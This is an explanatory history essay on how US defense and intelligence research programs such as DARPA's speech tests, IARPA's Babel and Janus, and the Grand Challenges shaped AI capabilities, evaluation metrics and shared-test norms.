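# How intelligence-agency research programs have shaped AI capabilities and norms

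## The agencies, the tasks and the measures of error

Since the 1960s, United States intelligence and defense agencies have paid universities and companies to build machines that recognize speech, faces, text and activity in video. Much of the money has gone through research programs, which last a few years and each have a technical goal and a program manager responsible for it. These programs belong to the history of artificial intelligence (AI) as much as to that of espionage, since most of the people who did the work, known in the field as performers, had ordinary jobs in laboratories and firms. To judge how far the agencies changed what AI systems can do, and how far they changed the habits of the people who build them, historians need to know who paid, who did the testing and what an error rate measures.

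### Who pays

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the oldest of the research funders discussed here. President Eisenhower created it as ARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and it was renamed DARPA in 1972. It is part of the Department of Defense. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2020), its job is to develop technologies that keep the US military technically superior.

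The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and deciphers communications, is part of the Defense Department, while the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) is not. Both belong to the "intelligence community", the group of federal agencies that collect and analyze intelligence, and for decades each bought its own research. In 1998 the CIA's director, George Tenet, founded a common research office, the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), based at the NSA. Sniffen (2004), in *ARDA, researcher for the spies*, found that ARDA had a website but was not listed in the government's official directory or the major commercial ones.

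According to PR Watch's *TIA's Different Names, Same Spy Games*, by 2006 the government was renaming ARDA the Disruptive Technology Office and moving it to the Director of National Intelligence, a post Congress had created in 2004 to oversee all the agencies. The move may have taken longer than the renaming, since the March 2009 *Data Mining Report* from the Director's staff (ODNI) still described the office as the NSA's in its account of late 2006. In 2007 the office merged with a CIA research center and a program of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles maps and satellite images, to form the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA). Defense One's *The future of intelligence* (2008) put IARPA's staff at about 80. In April 2026 the agency announced five AI-focused programs, on material that includes satellite imagery and open-source video (IARPA, 2026).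 In July it opened a digital marketplace to bring in companies, according to *IARPA Launches Solutions Marketplace to Streamline Industry Engagement* (Edwards, 2026).

IARPA's founders deliberately modeled it on DARPA. IARPA's first permanent director, Lisa Porter, had worked at DARPA, and neither agency has its own laboratory. DARPA, however, works for the armed forces, while IARPA works for the intelligence agencies. ODNI told Congress that IARPA does not itself put technology into the field. An operational agency has to take up the result, a handover that officials call transition.

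Informed people have disagreed about how much this research matters outside government. Bonvillian (2019), in *IARPA*, argues that the agency tends to pick problems with small commercial markets, such as processing languages that few companies care about. Steven Nixon, IARPA's acting director while it was being set up, expected the reverse. In AFCEA's trade-press article *Igniting a Technical Renaissance*, he predicted that industry would find far more use for tools that sort huge bodies of data than for anything resembling a stealth bomber. Rare languages fit Bonvillian's account well enough, but face recognition, which companies now sell for unlocking phones and sorting photographs, looks more like what Nixon had in mind.

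Defense and intelligence funding overlap because most American intelligence work happens inside the Defense Department. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Reorganization* names the NSA and two other Defense Department agencies as major collectors that absorb a large share of the intelligence budget. The best example in AI is TIPSTER, a 1990s program on searching and analyzing text. DARPA led it, funding and managing it jointly with the Defense Department and the CIA, and intelligence analysts received the resulting tools, according to NIST (2000). Some projects also moved from defense to intelligence agencies. PR Watch describes two contracts, one of them worth $19 million, that began under Total Information Awareness, a DARPA data-mining program, and continued at ARDA under new names. ARDA itself was classified inconsistently. Voorhees's *Overview of TREC 2004*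 lists it as a Defense Department body, although a CIA director had founded it. The office that ran a program and the intended users of its results are therefore more informative than the source of its budget.

### Who tests, and who supplies the data

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory in the Department of Commerce, usually runs the tests. NIST's *About TREC* explains that the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) began in 1992 as part of TIPSTER. NIST gives every participating group the same documents and questions, the groups run their search systems, and NIST scores the results. This is a common task evaluation, in which many groups attempt one task and a neutral referee scores them on one published measure. Bonvillian reports that about a quarter of IARPA's budget goes to independent testing and evaluation.

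NIST can be fair between competitors because it has no system of its own in the evaluation. But the sponsors often have a say in which task is tested, so a test can be fair to every competitor and still reflect the sponsors' interests, such as searching surveillance video.

Developers also need training data, and for speech and language much of it comes from the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania, which started in 1992 with DARPA money. The consortium collects recordings, transcripts and texts and licenses them to members and other buyers, so a small university group can work on the same recordings as a large company, including some first made for a government program.

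### Bledsoe's face matching

In January 1963, Woodrow Bledsoe, a mathematician at Panoramic Research, a small company in Palo Alto, California, proposed the first known attempt to recognize faces by computer. The project had no independent evaluator and no shared data. *A Facial Recognition Project Report* (Bledsoe, 1963) started with an easy version of the problem, in which every photograph is sharp and shows the face from the same angle. By March 1964, Bledsoe had moved on to faces photographed from several angles and in different light. He concluded that machine recognition across a large number of people was "beyond the state of the art".

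Bledsoe's method turned a face into a list of numbers, called a vector. A person marked landmarks on the photograph, such as the edges of the mouth and the eyes, and the computer calculated the distances between them. To identify a new photograph, the computer searched for the closest vector among those from a book of mugshots. Turning the head changes the distances, so Bledsoe gave much attention to correcting for rotation. *About Face* (Raji and Fried, 2021), a history of how researchers have tested face recognition, gives his speed as around 40 pictures an hour. At that rate, a file of 2,000 mugshots would take 50 hours to enter.

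Bledsoe scored the system by counting how many guesses it needed to reach the right person and dividing by the number of faces in the file. If the right mugshot came up on the 20th guess out of 2,000, the score was 1%. That is a good result for a file of 2,000, but in a file of two million the same score would mean 20,000 guesses.

Raji and Fried say only that the money for the face-matching work came from an "undisclosed intelligence agency", but Bledsoe's reports are addressed to the King-Hurley Research Group. In 1978 the *Washington Post* reporter Bill Richards described that group as a CIA front used for buying and selling small aircraft, and a book by Christopher Robbins also identified it as a CIA front a year later. Justine Lange, who traced the reports to a University of Texas storage facility in 2012 and 2013, sets out this evidence in the catalog note to the reports. In 2014 the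 CIA responded to a records request by refusing to confirm or deny that any such documents existed. The CIA probably wanted face matching itself, rather than passing on money for another office, but this is an inference.

Bledsoe's project also illustrates the difference between influencing capabilities and influencing norms. A capability is something a system can do under stated conditions and with a stated error rate, such as picking the right person out of a file of frontal photographs. A norm is a shared expectation among researchers about how work should be done, such as the expectation that anyone who announces a better speech recognizer will report its error rate on a test that rivals have also taken. Bledsoe added a little to capability, and measuring distances between features later became a popular technique. But researchers have to know about a norm to follow it, and a report addressed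 to a front company was unlikely to reach many of them.

A falling error rate is evidence about capability, but to show that an agency had changed a norm, one would want to see researchers the agency never funded adopting the practice too.

### Training data, test data and word errors

Most modern recognition systems learn from training data, which are examples that usually come with the right answers attached. Test data are separate examples for measuring how well the system learned. If the two overlap, the system can score well by memorizing. Tests of face recognition need new people as well as new photographs, because the system may have learned a person's face from other pictures. Raji and Fried report that the designers of the Janus benchmark, a set of face images and scoring rules that came out of an IARPA program, therefore chose 3,531 people who did not appear in the popular face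 collections of the time.

Keeping the two sets apart solves only part of the problem. When test data are public, anyone can download them, answers included, and check a system as often as they like. This is inexpensive and lets outsiders find mistakes in the test. But a developer who tries a hundred versions and keeps the best is partly selecting for luck on those particular items. The published score can then be higher than the system would achieve on new material, even if no one cheats.

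The remedy is to sequester the test data, which means withholding some or all of it from developers. In the strict form, developers hand over the system itself and the tester runs it. NIST tests commercial face recognition this way, according to the National Institute of Justice's *History of NIJ Support for Face Recognition Technology* (2020). In a looser form, which NIST used for the first Janus challenge in 2015, developers receive the test images, run their own systems and send back the outputs for scoring, so only the answers stay hidden. This secrecy means that everyone else has to trust the tester's data and arithmetic.

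For speech, the standard score is word error rate. A scoring program lines up the machine's transcript with a correct one and finds the smallest number of changes that would account for the differences. The formula is:

Word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted words, I the number of inserted words, and N the number of words actually spoken. Suppose a speaker says "the ship will leave the port at noon on Friday", which is ten words, and the machine writes "the ship will leave port at new moon on Friday". It has deleted the second "the", substituted "new" for "noon" and inserted "moon". With one error of each type, the word error rate is 3/10, or 30%.

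The denominator of word error rate counts only the words spoken, so a machine that inserts enough extra words can score above 100%. The measure also gives every word the same weight. Losing "the" raises the error rate as much as losing "noon", though "noon" matters much more to anyone waiting for the ship. Word error rate is excellent for comparing two systems on the same recordings, but it is a weaker guide to whether a transcript is fit for a particular use.

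### Errors in matching people

Face recognition covers two tasks. Verification, or one-to-one matching, checks whether two photographs show the same person, as a passport gate does. Identification, or one-to-many matching, searches a gallery of stored photographs for the person in a new one, who may not be in the gallery. Bledsoe's mugshot search was identification.

In both tasks the system gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and pairs that score above a chosen threshold count as matches. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that the system wrongly accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that it wrongly rejects. At a passport gate, a false match lets in a traveler with someone else's passport, and a false non-match delays the passport's rightful owner.

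The table below uses invented figures for a test with 100,000 different-person pairs and 1,000 same-person pairs, each scored from 0 to 100. The last column applies each false match rate to a search of a million stored faces for a person who is not among them.

| Threshold | Different-person pairs accepted (false match rate) | Same-person pairs rejected (false non-match rate) | False matches expected in a gallery of 1,000,000 |
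|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,000 (1%) | 10 (1%) | 10,000 |
| 70 | 100 (0.1%) | 30 (3%) | 1,000 |
| 80 | 10 (0.01%) | 100 (10%) | 100 |

Each row shows the same system at a different threshold. Raising the threshold from 60 to 80 cuts false matches a hundredfold but makes false non-matches ten times as common, so neither rate means much without the other. A vendor could advertise a false match rate of zero by setting the threshold so high that the system never accepts anyone.

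The last column multiplies the false match rate by the number of faces in the gallery. A rate of 0.01% would be respectable at a passport gate, which makes one comparison per traveler. A search of a million faces makes a million comparisons, so the same rate produces about 100 wrong candidates. If the person sought is in the gallery, the right photograph has a 90% chance of clearing the threshold, but about 100 wrong ones will clear it too. Many real systems show the operator only the top few candidates, which shortens the list but doesn't ensure that the first candidate is correct.

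For the same reason, the share of alerts that are wrong is a different measure from the false match rate. Raji and Fried cite a 2019 finding that the London Metropolitan Police's system wrongly identified 81% of the people it flagged. That figure is a share of the people flagged, while a false match rate is a share of all comparisons between different people, nearly all of which normally raise no alert. A false match rate well below 1% can produce such a figure when few of the people passing the camera are on the watchlist.

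An operator who wants an average of no more than one false match per search of a million-face gallery needs a false match rate of one in a million. Even at that rate, a search has about a 63% chance of returning at least one false match if the comparisons are independent. The system in the table would reach that rate only at a threshold well above 80, and at 80 it already misses one true match in ten.

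## The fixed-term research program and its manager

At DARPA and IARPA, program managers make most of the decisions about which error rates are worth paying to reduce, how far they should fall and by when. A program manager is an official, usually on a term of a few years, who designs a research program, picks the teams and sets their targets. People who study research funding call this arrangement the ARPA model, after DARPA's original name.

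A fixed-term research program differs from other ways of funding research mainly in who chooses the problem and who pays for failed attempts. With an investigator-led grant, a researcher proposes the question, other researchers review it, and the funder rarely interferes afterwards. A procurement contract is for something the government can already specify, and the supplier has to deliver it. In a prize contest, the sponsor announces a goal and pays whoever reaches it, so the losers work at their own expense. The manager of an ARPA-style program chooses the problem and the test, as a prize sponsor does, but pays several teams in advance to look for a method that nobody has yet.

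The type of legal agreement doesn't reliably show which of these is happening. For one 2026 program on decentralized AI, DARPA allows procurement contracts, cooperative agreements and "other transactions" (agreements exempt from most procurement rules).

### From pitch to handover

A program begins with a manager trying to convince the agency's leadership that it should exist. The manager usually does this by answering eight questions that George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, drew up for the purpose. Under DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*, the manager has to explain, without jargon, what the program is trying to do, how people do it today and where current practice falls short. The manager also has to explain what is new in the approach and why it should succeed, who would care, what the risks are, and how much money and time the program will take. Finally, the manager has to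 set the midterm and final "exams" that will show whether the program is working.

That last question has probably mattered most for AI, because answering it requires the manager to design a test before the research begins. None of the eight questions is about what harm success might do. ARPA-H (2024), the health agency modeled on DARPA, uses the same eight and adds two of its own, one about cost and access for patients and one about how people might misperceive or misuse the program.

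Once the leadership approves, the agency invites possible bidders to a proposers' day and publishes a solicitation, normally a "broad agency announcement". For Babel, its program on searching speech, IARPA gave bidders about 60 days to write a full proposal and warned them that nothing said at the proposers' day could change the published terms. Those terms fix the goal and the test but leave the method open. When bidders asked whether they could gather extra data, IARPA replied in *Babel BAA Questions* (2011) that the program would not pay for new audio collections, but that they could use other data if they gave a convincing reason. Jason Matheny, a later IARPA director, said in AFCEA's *Seeing Is Believing For Artificial Intelligence* that he wanted industry and universities to bring ideas the agency would not have thought of, and complained of bidders who "parrot back" what the government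 asks for.

The agency then funds several teams on the same problem. IARPA describes them as working "collaboratively and competitively". The teams publish and borrow one another's techniques, but they also know that not all of them will be funded to the end. A contract typically covers a base period followed by options that the government can decline, so the manager can drop a team that misses its targets by not taking up the next option. IARPA planned its video-search program ALADDIN to run for five years in this way, from late 2010 to late 2015.

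Testers outside the teams hold the evaluation data and do the scoring. The manager has the least control over the final step, transition, because an operational agency has to want the result and find money to run it. According to IARPA's *Our Programs*, the agency's most successful program at transition is Sirius, which built training games to reduce analysts' cognitive biases and has had more than 20 transitions.

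### Babel's plan

The Babel program addressed a problem that intelligence agencies face far more often than other organizations do. Thousands of hours of recordings arrive in a language that has suddenly become important, but few analysts understand it and no speech technology exists for it. Mary Harper, the program's manager, described this problem to bidders in 2011. In *Babel*, she noted that the world has more than 7,000 languages, some 330 of them with over a million speakers, and that speech researchers had studied only a few. Building a system for a new language took months or years, and she wanted to cut that to a week.

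She also told teams not to work on translation or the analyst's interface. They had to find where someone says a given word or phrase in a collection of recordings, so that the few people who knew the language could listen to the right passages.

The government supplied the speech recordings. Harper's *Data Resources to Support the Babel Program* describes a plan for about 2,000 people per language to sign consent forms and talk on the telephone, first to an automated system and then to a friend. A company would record them in a country where the language is widely spoken, with some speakers in cars, bars and shopping malls. It would then pass on the recordings and transcripts without the speakers' identities. The first four languages were Cantonese, Turkish, Pashto and Tagalog. Later ones included Tamil, Zulu, Igbo, Amharic, Guarani and Mongolian.

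In each period, teams spent about nine months developing methods on languages they knew about and a month being tested on them. Then IARPA revealed a "surprise" language, which was Vietnamese in the first period, and gave the teams a few weeks to build a system for it. A surprise language is a strong form of sequestered test data because teams cannot tune their systems to it before it is revealed.

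*Low-Resource Speech Recognition and Keyword-Spotting* (Gales, Knill and Ragni, 2017) reports that Babel ran from March 2012 to November 2016 and released data in 25 languages. Harper had expected 26. The difference probably comes from Pashto, which the program used twice. Gales and colleagues, whose Cambridge group took part, also describe the main tests, which the table compares with Harper's plan.

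| Period | Known languages, plus surprise | Planned weeks to build the surprise system | Share of speech transcribed, as planned | Transcribed speech in the main test | Search target, planned | Search target, main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 + 1 | 4 | 100% | 60–80 hours | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Option 1 | 5 + 1 | 3 | up to 75% | 10 hours | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Option 2 | 6 + 1 | 2 | up to 50% | 3 hours | 0.3 | 0.3 |
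| Option 3 | 7 + 1 | 1 | up to 50% | 40–60 hours | 0.3 | 0.6 |

IARPA originally planned to keep the target fixed while reducing data and time. It cut the data much more than planned, to three hours by the third period. For the last period it restored most of the data, doubled the target and added a second target, a word error rate below 50%. It also stopped supplying pronunciation dictionaries after the second period, but let teams collect text from the web and reuse data from other Babel languages. A fixed-term program is therefore less rigid than its planning charts suggest. The yearly scores are also an unreliable measure of progress, because the languages, data and rules all changed along with the systems.

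### Scoring a keyword search

The target figures in the table are term-weighted values. For each search term, the scorer works out the share of true occurrences that the system missed and the rate at which it reported occurrences that were not there. Averaged over all the terms, the score is:

Term-weighted value = 1 − (P_miss + 999.9 × P_fa)

P_miss is the miss rate. P_fa is the number of false alarms divided by the number of chances to make one, conventionally counted as the seconds of audio minus the true occurrences. A perfect system scores 1, a system that returns nothing scores 0, and one that returns mostly false alarms can score below 0.

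The figure of 999.9 comes from two assumptions behind the measure, which NIST had introduced for a 2006 test. Its designers set the penalty for a false alarm at a tenth of the value of a correct hit, and they assumed a 1 in 10,000 chance that a given term occurs in any given second. The odds against an occurrence are then 9,999 to 1, and a tenth of 9,999 is 999.9.

Suppose speakers use a word ten times in ten hours (36,000 seconds) of speech, and a system finds seven of the ten but also raises three false alarms. Its miss rate is 0.3. Its false-alarm rate is 3/35,990, which is multiplied by 999.9 to give a penalty of about 0.083. Subtracting both from 1 gives a score of about 0.62. Each false alarm lowers the score by about 0.028, and each miss lowers it by 0.1. If the word occurred only once, missing it would lower the score by 1.0. The measure therefore rewards finding rare words, which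 suits an analyst looking for a name.

Babel's first target of 0.3 was modest. A system could reach it by finding half of the occurrences, even with about seven false alarms per word in ten hours of audio. Harper's plan used the "actual" value, for which developers must choose their threshold before the test. Gales and colleagues report the "maximum" value, calculated at the threshold that turns out best, so their figures are slightly higher than the actual values would be.

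A system could be useful for searching even when its transcripts were very inaccurate. Gales and colleagues put typical word error rates in Babel at 30% to 70%. The recognizers kept a lattice, a network of the alternative words that might have been spoken at each moment, and the search used that instead of a single best transcript. It could still find the right word if the recognizer had ranked it fourth.

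### What the targets did to the research

The Cambridge results show how a test influences which methods researchers pursue. For Pashto, the group added text from the web to the language model, the part of a recognizer that predicts which words are likely to follow one another. This raised the vocabulary from about 14,000 words to 376,000. Word error rate barely changed, from 44.1% to 43.8%, but the score for search terms absent from the original training transcripts rose from 0.24 to 0.41. A group judged only on word error rate might well have stopped using the web text.

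The one-week deadline also affected how the team trained its models. A better, neural-network language model for Pashto took 125 hours to train by the standard method. That was more than five days, too long to be useful when the team had only seven days for the whole language. The team found a different training method that took under 11 hours and gave almost the same accuracy.

Other gains depended on the number of languages. Researchers trained one neural network on speech from several languages at once and used what it had learned about sounds in general to help with a new language. Training on 11 languages cut the word error rate in Swahili from 44.6% to 41.7% and raised the search score from 0.54 to 0.59. All the Babel teams adopted this approach, which was easy to do because the program had collected every language in the same format.

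The program started with four teams, led by IBM, the contractor BBN, the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon University. Only the IBM and BBN teams reached the final evaluation in 2016, where BBN had the best search score. Cambridge and Aachen universities still worked within IBM's team, but no university led a team by the end.

The last surprise language was Georgian. In *The Kaldi OpenKWS System*, Trmal, Wiesner and colleagues (2017) describe a baseline they built with Kaldi, a free speech-recognition toolkit, to help IARPA judge the participants. The baseline alone beat both goals, scoring 0.70 for search against a target of 0.60, with a word error rate of 38% against a target of 50%. NIST had opened the test to groups outside the program. Ten took part, and all but one used parts of Kaldi.

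This is a clear pass, but on only one language, and Georgian seems to have been a relatively easy one. When Gales and colleagues ran an earlier configuration of their system on seven of the later languages, Georgian scored highest at 0.60 and Igbo lowest at 0.29. An improved version reached 0.65 on Amharic but only 0.50 on Javanese. Babel was meant to make speech search possible in any language, and it produced a quick way of building systems whose quality still depended a good deal on the language.

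IARPA says in *Our Programs* that Babel's main impact was its datasets, "which are famous in the community", along with the development of Kaldi. The claim about data is well supported. The Linguistic Data Consortium sells the language packs for a nominal $25 each, and NIST reused Babel recordings in public speech-recognition challenges in 2020 and 2021. *The Faetar Benchmark* (2024), which tests recognition of a minority language spoken in southern Italy, traces speech benchmarks for languages with little data back to Babel. The claim about Kaldi is overstated, because researchers had begun the toolkit in 2009 and released it before Babel's teams started work, though Babel paid for some of its later development.

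### The Grand Challenges

DARPA's contests for driverless cars are the best-known alternative to this kind of program. In 2004 the agency offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle finished a 142-mile desert course between Barstow, California, and Primm, Nevada, in the shortest time under ten hours. Nobody could ride in the vehicle or steer it remotely. Teams received the route as a list of map coordinates about two hours before the start. No vehicle finished, so DARPA did not award the prize. The most successful vehicle, from Carnegie Mellon, traveled a little over seven miles.

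DARPA doubled the prize and ran the race again in October 2005, over 132 miles. Five vehicles completed the course, four of them within the time limit, and Stanford's won in just under seven hours. The 2007 Urban Challenge covered about 60 miles of streets on a disused air base, where the vehicles had to drive among other moving cars and obey California traffic law. Six of the 11 finalists finished, and Carnegie Mellon won.

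The improvement over 18 months was surprisingly large. The contest cost DARPA little because the teams and their sponsors paid for most of the work. It also led to something no transition plan would have included: Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, went on to start Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo.

A prize probably would not have worked for Babel's problem. Carmakers and universities had their own reasons to want a self-driving car, and a race across a desert is good publicity. Few sponsors would have spent a comparable sum on finding words in Igbo telephone calls, let alone recorded 2,000 Igbo speakers first. A race also produces little that other researchers can reuse. DARPA moved partway back toward a funded program in 2007, when it gave 11 of the Urban Challenge teams up to $1 million each in advance.

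### "Patient money" and yearly metrics

Anthony Tether, who launched the Grand Challenges, directed DARPA from 2001 to 2009, and some researchers remember him chiefly for insisting on numbers. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with text and speech. The senior ones recalled an earlier period of "patient money", when DARPA grants came without deliverables or even a statement of work. Researchers showed small demonstrations, and a result was considered good if no machine had done it before. One of them said that under Tether the attitude became "show me the metrics", every year.

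Some interviewees regretted the change because they thought yearly scoring had held back ideas that did not perform well immediately. Their main example was neural networks, which the field neglected until about 2011. Others welcomed the change. One said that comparing results on shared benchmarks had "really brought people together to exchange ideas", and another said that measurement had freed the field from methods that people liked for their elegance but that worked badly.

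The evidence for Tether's role is thin. The phrase "patient money", the remark about how people judged the old demonstrations and the complaint about yearly metrics all come from the same interviewee. Other participants credited or blamed the DARPA program managers Charles Wayne and Allen Sears, and Gururaja and colleagues point to an account that dates the agency's change of priorities to the mid-1980s. Heilmeier was asking for midterm exams a decade before that. Tether may have tightened an existing practice and made it harder for a sympathetic manager to ignore.

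The complaint deserves more weight than the chronology. A team that must beat a target score within 12 months will improve its existing system before it tries something that would probably make the score worse for several years. Babel's teams used neural networks throughout, but this is not a counterexample, because neural networks were already outperforming other methods by 2012. On the other hand, funding that allowed years without measurable results went to a small circle. The same senior researchers remember a field centered on a few American institutions where everybody knew everybody, and newcomers lacked the trust that made metrics unnecessary. A published test gave outsiders a way in, as the ten participants in the Georgian evaluation found. Yearly targets seem reasonable for a problem like Babel's, where the measure is close to what the user needs, but not for work whose first results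 nobody yet knows how to score.

### Evidence on whether the model works

DARPA's reputation rests mostly on famous successes, but they don't show how many successes an ordinary grant agency would have had with the same money. In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney (2019) try to define the DARPA model. They emphasize program managers' freedom to design programs, choose projects without following reviewers' rankings, and intervene once the work is under way. They expect the model to work best with a young technology, a clear mission and a gap left by existing funders. Their argument helps in deciding where to try the model, but it does not measure the model's effect.

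The better measurements come from ARPA-E, the Energy Department agency modeled on DARPA, which has kept records of the applicants it rejected. *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy* (Goldstein, Doblinger, Baker and Anadón, 2020) followed 25 startups that ARPA-E funded in 2010. They patented more than every comparison group. They also did better as businesses than the rejected applicants, though not significantly better than other clean-technology startups.

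Even so, ARPA-E's managers chose those companies because they looked promising, and promising companies patent more with or without help. Comparing funded with unfunded firms also can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the management. Isolating the manager's contribution would require giving similar teams similar sums, some under a manager with targets and some as plain grants, and no agency has run that experiment on AI. Intelligence programs are even harder to evaluate because the customer may be unable to say whether it used the result.

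### IARPA's prototype programs

In December 2025 IARPA announced the Emerging Technology Accelerator, which it called a "new type of program". IARPA's *ETA Proposers Day (ARCADE, COSMIC, DECIPHER, LOCUS, MOVES)* (2025) promised "lean, agile programs" to close the gap between emerging technology and its use by intelligence agencies. According to IARPA, more than 550 people attended the proposers' day in January 2026. IARPA released the five programs named in the title in April, and their subjects include circuit design and linguistic trends. In mid-2026 the accelerator was the only open call on IARPA's *R&D Opportunities*.

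The awards are other transaction agreements for prototypes, according to Executive Gov's *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities*. These agreements are meant to speed up awards, let companies build and revise in short rounds, and attract firms that do not normally work for the government. A project can qualify if such a firm, or a nonprofit research institution, plays a significant part in it.

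As in the older design, IARPA picks the topics, holds a proposers' day and publishes an open call, and the December announcement promises "rigorous assessment of relevant performance". But the accelerator is meant to produce something an agency could use directly from technology that is already emerging, whereas Babel's teams had nearly five years to find methods that did not exist when they signed up. This moves transition from the end of the program to the start. The announcement does not mention rival teams losing their funding or a hidden test comparable to Babel's surprise language, though the terms sent to bidders may include them.

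The Solutions Marketplace, which opened to companies on August 1, 2026, departs further from the fixed-term program, because a company with a finished product does not need a four-year plan or a manager's annual evaluation. In a LinkedIn statement that Edwards quotes, Jack Cooper, IARPA's acting deputy director, called it a "streamlined pathway for industry partners".

For an agency that wants working software soon, this is a sensible trade, since private firms now build much of what IARPA once had to commission. People outside government are likely to be worse off. Babel's most durable products were its recordings and its contribution to a free toolkit, and both came from years of research on a problem that no company had solved. A firm adapting its own product for an intelligence agency has little reason to record thousands of volunteers and sell the results for $25.

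## Shared tests and the revival of speech and translation research

Babel's teams had shared recordings, an agreed scoring method and an outside tester. American speech researchers in the 1970s had none of these, and by the second half of that decade DARPA funded almost no speech recognition work. When the agency resumed funding in the mid-1980s, it introduced a new way of testing that has since spread through most of machine learning.

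### Pierce's attacks and the funding gap

The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had been funding machine translation for about a decade when they set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) in 1964 to advise them on it. John Pierce, a Bell Laboratories executive who had managed the teams behind the transistor and the first communications satellite, chaired the committee. It was pessimistic about machine translation, and its 1966 report urged the agencies to spend their money "hardheadedly toward important, realistic, and relatively short-range goals".

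In 1969 Pierce attacked speech recognition research in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He compared the field's appeal to that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline", a line quoted in Koch and Peterson's history of AI research, *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024). His more serious complaint was about method. "The work has been an experience, not an experiment," he wrote, as quoted by the linguist Mark Liberman in *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (2018). Pierce said that the typical researcher spent a lot of money on an elaborate system that "either does very little or flops in an obscure way", and that nobody learned anything definite from it.

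Between about 1975 and 1986 the government funded very little research on speech or translation. People usually blame Pierce, but DARPA ran a speech program from 1972 to 1975, after his letter appeared, so disappointment with that program probably contributed too. Some work continued. In *Later Years*, Jonathan Slocum recalls taking over a machine translation project at the University of Texas in January 1979. He had a good education in language processing but knew "virtually nothing" about machine translation, a gap he later attributed to ALPAC's report.

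### The parts of a common task evaluation

Liberman describes the form of common task evaluation that DARPA used. After consulting the researchers, the organizers publish a plan that defines the task. At the start they also release the scoring software, the training data and some practice test data, but they withhold the final test data. Tests follow at regular intervals, and after each one the teams meet to explain their systems to the sponsor and to one another.

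Each part removes a way for a demonstration to mislead. When all teams use the same recordings, none can do well by choosing a speaker who is easy to understand. Publishing the measure in advance stops teams from picking their most flattering figure afterwards. A neutral referee has nothing to gain from lenient scoring, and a regular schedule obliges teams to report in bad years as well as good ones. The duty to explain methods lets the losing teams copy the winner and means that even a failed system teaches the field something, which was Pierce's main demand.

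The people who ran DARPA's first speech tests had to work out many of the details as they went. The National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST in 1988, refereed the tests. *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*, by the Bureau's David Pallett, is a candid record of them. The teams' systems had to transcribe questions and commands that volunteers had read aloud, using a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. At first the teams could not agree on what counted as a word. The official transcripts had "San-Diego" as one word, while BBN's system printed two. Carnegie Mellon's system printed "CITRUS-1" for one pronunciation of "citrus". A program that only compared the texts would have marked both as errors. Three of the participants had written their own scoring programs, so the Bureau combined the best features into a standard program and sent it to everyone.

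Choosing the test sentences and speakers also caused problems. For the October 1987 test, the Bureau reused ten sentences from each of four speakers because BBN's system had made mistakes on them in March. This was meant to make progress easier to show, but nobody did the analysis. Before the June 1988 test, researchers noticed that eight of its 12 speakers also appeared in another part of the collection. They agreed on a standard training set of 72 other people so that no system would be trained on the test speakers' voices.

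### Sears, Wayne and the first results

Koch and Peterson trace the idea of shared tests to DARPA's Allen Sears, who had only a small budget for speech in 1985 and wanted to show what the money achieved. They say Charles Wayne, who had just arrived from the NSA, then organized the first contest in 1987. Participants more often credit Wayne. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, write that he restarted funding in the mid-1980s and that no other kind of program could have won support in America at the time.

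The dates don't quite fit. AI Magazine (2020) lists Wayne as a DARPA program manager from 1988 to 1992 and from 2001 to 2005, but Pallett writes that researchers planned the tests at a DARPA meeting in the fall of 1986. Wayne may have been involved before he formally took the job. Sears probably deserves credit for the idea, and Wayne for making it an institution and extending it from speech to text.

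In the 1987 contest, a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon competed against BBN's hidden Markov model. This type of statistical model represents speech as a chain of unseen states that roughly correspond to pieces of sounds. It learns from recordings how likely each state is to follow another and what each tends to sound like. According to John Makhoul of BBN, linguists had dismissed the technique as "dumb engineering". Koch and Peterson report that BBN won narrowly, and that a hidden Markov model won easily the next year, when five more teams took part.

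The first round of this contest, the founding story of the method, was not a fair comparison. Pallett records that in March 1987 BBN used sentences from four speakers whose voices its system had been trained on. A month later Carnegie Mellon used different sentences, from ten speakers who were new to its system, which is harder. The Bureau did not choose one set of sentences for both kinds of system until June 1988. By then Carnegie Mellon, which had lost the first round, had its own hidden Markov system, called Sphinx. Its change of method is better evidence for the statistical approach than the narrow score in the first round.

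### Why researchers accepted the tests

Many researchers disliked the tests at first. One told Liberman that it was "like being in first grade again". Liberman gives three reasons why the method survived. The first is that sponsors could defend the spending with a neutral score that was hard to fake and could be plotted from year to year. In a talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011), he described the method's original purpose as a safeguard against fraud.

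Researchers also used the scoring software between tests. They could change one part of a system, run it on the practice data and see at once whether the change had helped. People who had objected to two tests a year began testing themselves every hour. Most of the gains were small, and Liberman jokes that a 1% improvement was a reason for champagne, but nobody could have detected them by watching demonstrations.

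The meetings became valuable enough that groups came without being paid. In 1991 DARPA was funding ten groups in spoken language, according to Wayne's *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs*, and AT&T took part in the tests voluntarily. The ten funded groups also show that DARPA did not simply give the money to the winner, contrary to what Koch and Peterson's description of Sears's plan implies. By 2002 many unfunded groups were taking part. DARPA paid for the data and the scoring but not for these groups' research, so it learned about their methods very cheaply.

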